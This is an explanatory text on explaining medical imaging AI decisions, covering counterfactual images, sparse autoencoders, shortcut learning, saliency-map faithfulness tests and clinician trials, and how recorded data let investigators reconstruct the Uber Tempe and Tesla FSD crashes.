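A *counterfactual image* shows how a scan would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, generate such images for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that leaves small lesions on the retina. Their method adds some random noise to the original photograph and then removes the noise step by step. At each step, one network pushes the picture towards a realistic retina, a classifier pushes it towards the chosen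 diagnosis, and a penalty keeps it close to the original. For a diseased eye, the result should be an image of the same eye without the lesions that the classifier responded to.

An ordinary classifier guided the image changes poorly, often making them too faint to see. A *robust* classifier, trained not to be misled by tiny changes to an image, produced clear lesions but was less accurate, at 74.4 percent averaged over healthy and diseased eyes, against 80.7 percent for the ordinary one. Ilanchezian and colleagues combined the two by keeping the robust classifier's changes close to the ordinary one's direction. A clinic could still diagnose with the ordinary classifier and lose no accuracy, but the picture explaining the diagnosis would partly reflect the robust one.

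Ophthalmologists and AI researchers picked out the generated photograph from a set of three in 36 percent of trials, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The generated images are therefore realistic, but a realistic image does not necessarily show why the classifier made its decision. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that a generated image may reflect the tendencies of the image generator instead of those of the classifier.

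The penalty that keeps the picture close to the original is also hard to set. At high settings, traces of the lesions remained in the supposedly healthy eye. At a low setting, the lesions disappeared, but the blood vessels changed too, and a doctor might mistake these changes for part of the explanation.

Each image took 1.14 minutes on average on a data-centre processor. Generating images for 300 scans a day would take 5.7 hours, which fits overnight, but a scan processed on its own could take longer because the average comes from batches of five. It makes more sense to generate these images only when a radiologist asks for one or disagrees with the model.

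### Which internal features

An image model turns a scan into a long list of numbers, and each number usually mixes several unrelated properties. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that converts this list into a much longer one in which only a few entries are active at a time. It learns by reconstructing the original list from those few entries. Ideally, each entry, or *feature*, represents one recognisable thing, such as a kidney or a particular type of scan.

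Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on about 910,000 CT and MRI images. One of the models they studied, BiomedParse, represents each image as 1,536 numbers and had an AUC of 0.907 on anatomy tasks. The ten most useful sparse features recovered 87.8 percent of this performance. If that is a simple ratio, their AUC was about 0.80. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the ten features would have kept only about 73 percent of the model's advantage over guessing.

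Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the autoencoder's features mean anything. The autoencoder could reconstruct an untrained network's random codes well, explaining up to 91.5 percent of the variation, even though those codes had little use for any task.

A language model described each feature based on the images that activated it most. A separate run of the same model then picked the right description out of five for 70 of the 100 clearest BiomedParse features. No clinician checked the descriptions, and the images excluded disease, so these results don't show that the features would help explain a cancer diagnosis.

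*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) comes closer to that use. In a mammogram model, the features most active for masses and suspicious calcifications often matched the marked areas, while other features revealed irrelevant factors that influenced the model. For now, these features are more useful to engineers looking for faults than to a radiologist reading one scan.

### Reasons written by a vision-language model

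A medical vision-language model can explain a scan to a doctor in writing, but asking for written reasoning can make its answer worse. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that both general and medical models often answered questions about medical images less accurately when they reasoned in writing first. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models misread subtle signs in the image and that further reasoning builds on the mistake.

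The text may also have little connection to the image. *MedGround* (2026) notes that these models can describe a finding without reliably locating it. A model might write "spiculated nodule in the right upper lobe" because such phrases are common in reports about older smokers.

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a test of whether a model relies on the scan. The model answers the same questions with the real scan, a blank image, a scan with shuffled pixels, no image, and a similar-looking scan from another case. If it answers 80 percent of questions correctly with the real scans and 65 percent with blank images, the scans account for only 15 points of its accuracy. Asking the same question several times can't replace this test because, as Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) report in *Conviction Without Evidence*, how consistently a model gives the same verdict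 is independent of whether it bases that verdict on the image.

A model's written reasoning may describe the scan correctly and still not be the reason for its diagnosis. As with driving models, researchers can test this by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. However, *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) notes that a medical model may change its answer simply because it follows whatever text it receives. The test therefore has to separate this effect from that of the model's own reasoning.

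Better training data can help. For *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had experts annotate 12,000 medical images and link each reasoning step to a marked region. Training on this data significantly improved how well the models' text matched the images. It also gives the radiologist a marked region to check for each statement. It is reasonable to show such text only when these regions come with it. Without them, the text is better treated as a draft report than as an account of how the model decided.

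### Finding a shortcut before the model goes into use

All of these methods can explain a single scan, but some faults only become clear across thousands. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several found in medical models, including the make of the scanner, surgical ink on skin, and chest drains on X-rays. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on one will miss untreated patients.

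In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was the label on 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images. On new images from both hospitals together, the model's AUC was 0.931. Ranking those images only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861.

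The AUC was lower when each hospital system was assessed separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai, 0.733 for NIH, and 0.815 for a third system, in Indiana. A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9 percent of X-rays from the two training hospitals. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right.

These heatmaps show that a network can recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model used this information. A further experiment gives much stronger evidence. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital:

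| Pneumonia in training data | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When a patient's hospital was predictive of disease, the model appeared to improve but performed worse at other hospitals. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the difference between the two columns in the second row is far too large to be due to chance.

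Removing the metal token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* similarly reports that COVID-19 models still learned cues about the source of the data after researchers had cropped the X-rays to the lungs. Sourget et al. (2024) point out in *Mask of truth* that an explanation of one image may miss a cue that is present everywhere, such as scanner noise.

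A model that will serve only one hospital can also be unsafe. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish X-rays taken in the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two used different machines and had different rates of pneumonia.

The team behind the nodule model can look for such faults by comparing the pooled AUC with the AUC within each hospital, and by training a second network to see whether it can predict each image's source. It can then average heatmaps over many scans and look for highlighted regions that have no medical relevance. If it suspects a particular cue, it can add or remove that cue and see whether the diagnosis changes. Counterfactual images can help with this. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) report that their counterfactual images detected shortcut learning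 in a chest X-ray classifier and helped reduce it. Finally, the team can test the model on scans from a hospital that contributed no training data.

This use of explanations takes the most computing time. Masking maps for 10,000 scans take 56 hours at 20 seconds each, and counterfactual images take almost eight days at the speed of the retinal method. The work can take this long because nobody is waiting for a diagnosis. A fault found at this stage also affects no patients.

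### Matching the method to the question

If the nodule team can pay radiologists to label findings, a concept bottleneck gives the explanation that a radiologist can check most directly. If the team has bought a finished model, a masking map computed in advance is easier. In both cases, the team should first check whether the model relies on shortcuts.

| Clinical question | Method | When to compute it | What to check first |
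|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the evidence? | Masking map or Shapley values for regions | While the scan waits | Whether new random masks give the same map |
| Which findings led to the result? | Concept bottleneck | With the prediction | Accuracy for each finding, as well as for the diagnosis |
| What does this case look like? | Prototypes or similar past cases | With the prediction, or while the scan waits | Accuracy at this hospital, and whether compression changes the matches |
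| What would change the result? | Counterfactual image | On request or overnight | Whether the model in use changes its answer, and whether anything unrelated changed |
| Which internal features respond? | Sparse autoencoder | During development | Whether clinicians agree with the feature names on scans that show disease |
| Can the system explain itself in words? | Written rationale with marked regions | While the scan waits | Whether the answer changes with a blank or different scan |
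| Does the model rely on a shortcut? | Analysis of thousands of scans | Before release | Accuracy within each hospital and at an outside one |

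## Testing whether medical explanations are faithful and help clinicians

A hospital has to test separately whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer and whether it helps clinicians. A heatmap can help a radiologist diagnose a lung nodule even if it has little to do with the model's reasoning, and a completely faithful heatmap can make no difference to the diagnosis. Engineers can test faithfulness with the model, a set of scans and some computing time, but testing usefulness requires clinicians to make diagnoses, including in cases where the model is wrong.

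### Scrambling the model

One faithfulness test checks whether a heatmap depends on what the model has learned. An engineer replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and makes a new heatmap of the same scan. The randomized model can no longer detect nodules, so its heatmap should look different. If the heatmap hardly changes, it mostly reflects the scan itself, perhaps the outlines of the ribs and heart, and would look just as convincing for an untrained model.

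Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran this test on eight heatmap methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax, in which air around the lung can make it collapse. They compared maps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no shared structure. A method passed if scrambling the model changed its maps at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did. Five methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both sets.

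If a method passes, its map depends on the model's weights in some way. The map can still highlight the wrong region, so the method needs a further test.

### Hiding what the heatmap marks

A deletion test, such as the exclusion test that Jethani and colleagues used, hides the regions with the highest scores on the explanation map and measures how far the model's output falls. Suppose the nodule model gives a cancer score of 0.80, and hiding the highest-scoring 5 percent of the scan lowers it to 0.35. The holes themselves might cause some of this drop. If hiding random patches of the same size lowers the cancer score to 0.70 on average, 0.35 of the 0.45 drop can be attributed to the map's choice of regions.

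The result of a deletion test also depends on how much of the map counts as important. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, therefore repeated the test at thresholds from 5 to 95, replacing the marked pixels of skin images with random ones. Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by restoring the most important parts of a degraded image. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* does this for brain tumour scans and COVID-19 X-rays, using curves to show how accuracy and confidence recover.

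Another approach is to alter the scan slightly so that the model's answer changes, then check whether the heatmap changes too. Zhang, Chao and colleagues did this with a commercial prototype in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. The altered X-rays reduced its AUC by 8.6 percent without affecting the heatmap. Experts identified the altered images correctly less than 44.8 percent of the time. A radiologist could therefore see a normal-looking X-ray and a familiar heatmap beside a wrong answer. Because the alterations were deliberate, the experiment shows that this failure is possible but not how often it happens in practice.

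### Training the model a second time

To test repeatability, engineers train the same network twice from different random starting points and compare the two heatmaps of each scan. In Arun and colleagues' experiment, the most repeatable method was XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. Its maps had a similarity of 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, with similarities of 0.18 and 0.27.

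XRAI also failed the scrambling test on both sets of X-rays. Its maps for the two networks may agree so well because they follow the regions of the image more than anything either network learned. A method that ignored the model would be perfectly repeatable, so a high repeatability score means little unless the method also passes the scrambling test.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different signs of pneumonia, and their different maps could then both be faithful. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not match, but consider some stability desirable. When a supplier retrains the nodule model, the heatmap for the same patient may shift even though the diagnosis stays the same, so a hospital should repeat its tests after every update.

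### Comparing heatmaps with experts' marks

Researchers often compare a heatmap with the area that a radiologist has outlined. One common score is *intersection over union*, the area that both mark divided by the area that either marks. If the heatmap covers 10 square centimetres, the radiologist outlines 4 and the two areas overlap by 3, the score is 3 / (10 + 4 − 3) = 0.27.

Scoring a heatmap by its overlap with a radiologist's outline measures agreement with people, so a faithful heatmap can score zero. If a pneumonia model relied on the metal token in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, a faithful heatmap would highlight the token and miss the outline completely. A heatmap that highlighted the lungs would score much better but hide the model's reliance on the token. Descriptions of these tests sometimes merge faithfulness with agreement. For example, *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for heatmaps,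 evaluates whether they highlight regions that influence the prediction and treats this as aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning.

Arun and colleagues scored how well each heatmap overlapped the experts' marks, with 1 meaning that it covered every pixel the experts marked and no others. They compared these scores with those of networks trained specifically to find the abnormality, and with those of a single average of all the experts' marks in the training and validation data, used for every patient.

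| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average mark for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method significantly better than the average mark, which contains no information about the patient. For SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of integrated gradients, heatmaps from a network with random weights overlapped the pneumonia marks better than the trained network's heatmaps did, so overlap can't replace a faithfulness test.

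*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) tested seven methods on three types of network against radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark on findings that were small, as nodules are, or had complex shapes. Its coarse grid probably explains much of this. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the model was more confident, so its maps are least dependable on the doubtful scans where a radiologist would most want help.

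Results on three-dimensional scans are worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of a standard network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core. Heatmaps can also match medical criteria on the researchers' own dataset but not on others, as *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports for glaucoma, an eye disease.

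Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any explanation can match them. Chanda and colleagues asked clinicians to name the features behind their diagnoses of skin lesions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image and 0.27 between a clinician and the AI.

If a hospital wants to locate an abnormality, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to do that. The network's outline of a nodule helps the radiologist find it, but doesn't explain why a separate model classified the nodule as malignant.

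### What an explanation adds to the advice

Clinicians often diagnose better after seeing an AI's diagnosis, with or without an explanation. Four experiments measured what the explanation adds by also testing AI advice without one.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see AI predictions with or without heatmaps.

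In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 experiment, 116 clinicians distinguished melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. They worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and an explanation that named the suspicious features and outlined them on the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer version of the system on 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. In the fourth experiment, described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, with an AI prediction, and with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap.

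| Experiment | No AI | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The explanations added between 0.8 and 2.8 percentage points. In experiments that included a group without AI, the AI advice alone added more, between 2.9 and 6.1 points. The gain from explanations was statistically significant in the 2025 experiment but not in the 2024 one or among the neurosurgeons. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the uncertainty ranges for the gains with and without heatmaps overlap widely.

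The 2025 result is encouraging but small. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so 2.8 points is less than half an image per person. They also saw every image first with plain advice and then again with the explanation, so the second look may account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few of the medical images they see, though the evidence they cite comes from radiology. They offer other reasons why this version did better than the one from 2024: the AI was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident about instead of all of them.

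### When the advice is wrong

Jabbour and colleagues deliberately biased some of their models. When clinicians saw these models' predictions, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without AI. When they also saw heatmaps, it was 9.1 points lower. The difference of about 2 points was not significant, and its uncertainty range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The heatmaps may have had no effect or reversed more than half of the loss. They did not eliminate it, even though, according to the University of Michigan, they plainly showed that the AI was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

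A 2024 experiment in the journal Radiology compared two kinds of explanation. In it, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw a local explanation, a box around the region behind the advice. The other saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, which the researchers counted as a global explanation.

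| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Correct overall | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| Time on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Physicians who saw boxes did better overall but slightly worse when the AI's advice was wrong. The difference with wrong advice was not significant, but each physician saw only two such cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. One X-ray showed a collapsed left lung. When the AI suggested pneumonia instead, 4 of 19 physicians with a box and 7 of 39 with an example gave the right diagnosis. When the AI's advice was correct, at least 90 percent of each group did.

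Every participant received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than advice alone. Radiologists on the research team drew the boxes and chose the examples, so the results are about how an explanation is presented. A heatmap from a real model would often be less precise than those boxes.

Chanda and colleagues (2024) found changes in the same direction. Clinicians agreed with the AI in 79.5 percent of cases with explanations, up from 77.1 percent without them, a statistically significant rise. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0 to 67.9 percent, though this rise could be due to chance. Together, these experiments show that wrong advice causes substantial automation bias and that explanations don't reliably correct it, but the evidence that explanations make it worse is weaker.

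### Confidence, trust and time

The explanations in the 2024 skin experiment raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 percent and their trust in the AI by 18 percent, but their accuracy rose by less than one point. Clinicians trusted the AI almost equally when it was confident about its prediction (6.95) and when it was uncertain (6.96), so they did not become noticeably better at telling when it deserved trust.

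Other research often measures trust but not accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven imaging studies. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive. In an experiment with 118 participants that the other review rates as well designed, counterfactual images did better than two kinds of heatmap on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so even a strong preference is little evidence of how the images would affect diagnosis.

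Ratings can also fail to reflect a real effect. In the experiment with 220 physicians, the type of explanation changed physicians' accuracy and speed but had no significant effect on their confidence or on how useful they found the advice.

Physicians spent about four seconds less on advice with a box than on advice with an example. Over 300 scans a day, that would save a department roughly 20 minutes. But the box group also accepted wrong advice faster, so they may have saved some of that time by checking less.

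The 2025 eye-tracking results suggest that explanations took dermatologists little extra effort. When they agreed with the AI, their eyes stopped an average of 14.2 times per image with plain advice and 16.7 times with an explanation. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. Each stop lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the explanation added around a second of looking. This is only a rough measure of effort, because decision time also includes thinking and moving the eyes.

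### What lets a clinician catch the error

An explanation exposes a model's mistake only if the mistake is visible in it, the clinician looks closely enough to notice, and independent evidence confirms it. As an invented example, suppose half of the model's errors are visible, clinicians look closely at 60 percent of those, and they have the evidence to confirm 70 percent of the errors they examine. The explanation then exposes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21 percent of the errors, so most remain unexposed even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

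Heatmaps reveal only some errors. A faithful map could show that the nodule model relied on a metal token. But if the model looked at the right nodule and wrongly judged it malignant, the map would highlight the nodule and look sensible. A named finding makes this kind of error easier to catch, because a radiologist who reads "spiculated" can see that the edge is smooth. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports a similar limit from interviews about AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. Explanations of individual lesions helped users find local errors, because users could verify each lesion, but didn't let them evaluate the logic of the overall classification.

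The independent evidence might be an earlier scan, a blood test or a clear view of the feature itself. Jabbour and colleagues' participants had symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, and their heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas, but most of the harm from biased advice remained. One likely reason is that a heatmap shows only a location, so the clinician has to work out what the model detected there. A hospital doctor can't tell from a bright patch over a bone that the model is responding to bone density, or that this is a reason to ignore its diagnosis. Training or a written warning might help, but this experiment didn't test either.

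Reviewed diagnosis usually leaves enough time to look, unlike the timed task in which Swaroop and colleagues' participants followed poor advice more often.

Explanations can make wrong advice more acceptable because they accompany wrong answers too. A heatmap program, for example, draws a map for every output, and the map for a mistake can look as tidy as the map for a correct answer. Chanda and colleagues describe how confirmation bias can then mislead a dermatologist. The AI diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of a mole. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the AI based its diagnosis on it, so the AI seems to confirm the finding independently. But the heatmap shows only where the AI responded, not what it responded to, which may have been a ruler or a pen mark in the same area.

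### How a higher average can hide harm

In this invented experiment, each group makes 1,000 diagnoses, and the AI is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100. The table gives the number of correct diagnoses.

| | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 720 (80%) | 60 (60%) | 78.0% |
| Advice alone | 810 (90%) | 50 (50%) | 86.0% |
| Advice with explanation | 855 (95%) | 30 (30%) | 88.5% |

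With the explanation, clinicians make 45 more correct diagnoses where the AI is right, but they catch only 30 of its 100 errors instead of 50. Reporting only the 2.5-point rise in overall accuracy (the last column) would hide those 20 additional mistakes. If the mistakes are mostly missed cancers and the 45 additional correct diagnoses mostly spare patients a repeat scan, the hospital would be better off without the explanation.

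The overall effect also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If e is its error rate, then

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × gain when the AI is right − e × loss when it is wrong

With a gain of 5 points and a loss of 20, the explanation leaves overall accuracy unchanged when the model's error rate, e, is 20 percent, and lowers it when e is higher. Medical models often make more errors at a new hospital, as the pneumonia and breast-mass models did, so an explanation that helped where the developers tested it could reduce accuracy elsewhere.

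### A minimum evaluation

A hospital can learn most of what it needs from a modest experiment, provided that it includes the right comparison and the right cases.

1. **Check faithfulness before recruiting anyone.** Engineers run the scrambling test and compare deletion with random patches of the same size, using the hospital's own scans. If the explanation fails either test, clinicians should not see it. Overlap with experts' marks goes in the results under its own name.
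2. **Use advice without an explanation as the control.** As in a trial of emergency alerts, the team randomly assigns clinicians to three groups: no AI, advice alone, and the same advice with the explanation. If the same clinicians work both with and without the explanation, half should start with it, and several weeks should pass before they see the same scans again.
3. **Include cases where the model is wrong.** These should be the model's real mistakes, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot.
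4. **Record each outcome separately.** For every case, the software saves the diagnosis, the time from the appearance of the advice to the final answer, and any ratings of confidence and trust. The team then reports all of them separately for right and wrong advice.
5. **Set the limit in advance.** Before the experiment, the hospital decides how much accuracy on the model's errors it is willing to lose, whatever happens to the average.

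Some published experiments leave out the third step. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, which its researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Such a study can show that explanations make people accept good advice, but it can't detect harm from accepting bad advice. By contrast, in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, physicians read 16 cases, and the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses omitted the right one in eight of them. This gives researchers plenty of errors to analyse, but participants may notice that the AI is often wrong and become more careful than they would be at work.

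A compromise is to give clinicians wrong advice in about a quarter of the test cases, then weight the results to match the model's actual error rate. If the model is wrong 10 percent of the time in practice, the team multiplies clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right by 0.9 and their accuracy when it is wrong by 0.1, then adds the two. This corrects the average but doesn't remove the effect of any extra suspicion that the errors caused.

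An additional group can show whether clinicians use an explanation's content or merely respond to its presence. For *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons given for an AI's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the doctors, so that each factor appeared with the wrong contribution. If doctors accept advice with shuffled reasons as readily as advice with real ones, the reasons aren't helping them judge the advice.

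The number of wrong cases largely determines how many clinicians the experiment needs. Each group needs about 95 diagnoses of those cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 50 to 30 percent, as in the invented example. It needs around 1,400 to have the same chance of detecting a rise in agreement with wrong advice from 63 to 68 percent, about the size seen in the 2024 skin experiment. At 20 wrong cases per clinician, that is 70 clinicians in each group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's diagnoses tend to resemble each other. A single hospital can rarely recruit that many, so it should either share the experiment with others or report how large a loss its results can't rule out.

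## Recording a fast decision so that it can be explained later

A car can brake for a pedestrian at once and save enough data to reproduce the decision, so that engineers can run slow explanation methods afterwards. This *deferred explanation* can prevent later accidents, but it comes too late to prevent the one under investigation.

### What to store

To reproduce a decision, engineers need the same inputs, the same software and a way to check that the second run matches the first.

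| What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, as the model received them | Nobody can run the model again or test a changed scene |
| Version and settings of the model and other software | Engineers may explain a different model from the one that drove |
| Internal outputs: detected objects, their labels, predicted paths and the car's plan | Nobody can see where the error began, or check that the replay matches the drive |
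| Random seeds | A model that starts from random values, as Alpamayo-R1 does, may plan a different path |
| Times of each sensor reading, result and command | A late result looks the same as a punctual one |
| Fallback status and the driver's inputs | Nobody can tell whether the software, a backup system or a person was in control |

Software that tracks objects from frame to frame also depends on what it detected earlier, so the recording has to include the tracker's memory at the start or begin well before the event.

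Emergency alerts need similar records. A hospital should save the readings behind a sepsis alert as they stood when the alert appeared, because staff may correct the chart or add test results an hour later.

### How much space 30 seconds takes

The estimate below is for a car with eleven cameras, eight radars and one *lidar*, a laser scanner that measures distances. The data rates are assumed, and a team should replace them with its own.

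| Data | Assumption | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 10 frames a second, 3 MB per uncompressed frame | 9.9 GB |
| Lidar | 1 million points a second, 16 bytes each | 480 MB |
| Radars | 0.1 MB a second each | 24 MB |
| Internal outputs | 200 objects, 1 kB each, 10 times a second | 60 MB |
| Vehicle signals, times and seeds | 0.1 MB a second | 3 MB |
| Total | | 10.5 GB |

Compressing the video to a twentieth of its size would reduce the total to about 1.1 GB. But that much compression changes the pixels, so the model might label an ambiguous object differently. For the seconds around a crash, the uncompressed images are worth the space. Each recording can leave out the model if the developer archives every version and the car stores the version's identifier.

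The car can keep the latest 30 seconds in memory and save them permanently after a collision, hard braking or a takeover. These triggers don't catch near misses that neither the software nor the driver noticed, so the car should also save some 30-second windows at random. The internal outputs and vehicle signals take only 7.6 GB an hour, so it is practical to keep them for the whole trip.

### The collision in Tempe

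On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

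| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
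| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar detected the woman first, and the lidar made all the later detections. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled her as a pedestrian. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

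The software then detected an emergency but delayed its response for one second. Uber had added this pause, called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave her no warning. When the pause ended, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

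The NTSB could establish this because the car had recorded each label, predicted path and plan, along with the time of each. Uber supplied the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback. Speed and motion data from separate recorders fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, agreed with Uber's. The investigators did not need a heatmap or Shapley values to find the discarded positions or the one-second pause.

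Video from inside the car showed that the operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed. A 30-second recording of the software alone would have left out most of this.

Because of a communication delay, the records don't show whether the car began its planned slowdown before the operator grabbed the wheel. The timeline also leaves out what in the lidar data caused the label to change.

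Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after its label changes. It also removed the pause and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the driver must supervise. It wants to know whether FSD recognises when glare, fog or dust is blinding its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD gave no alert about its cameras until immediately before impact. In additional crashes revealed by Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

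Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Recordings are of little use if the company can't find the relevant ones, and Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit of late crash reports (NHTSA, 2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection fault that it said had since been fixed.

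In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more detailed records of each crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers much of what the NTSB had for Tempe:

| Question | Tempe | Tesla crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Which software was driving? | Version recorded | NHTSA requested the FSD and firmware versions |
| What did it detect? | Label and predicted path at each change | NHTSA requested video with and without annotations |
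| What did it plan to do? | Plans recorded with times | NHTSA requested drawings of the planned path |
| When did it warn the driver? | 0.2 seconds before impact | NHTSA requested the time from the last visibility alert to the crash |
| Would newer software have helped? | Uber ran it on the recorded data | NHTSA requested an assessment, or a reason why none is possible |

The last column lists requests, so it doesn't show how much Tesla's cars had recorded.

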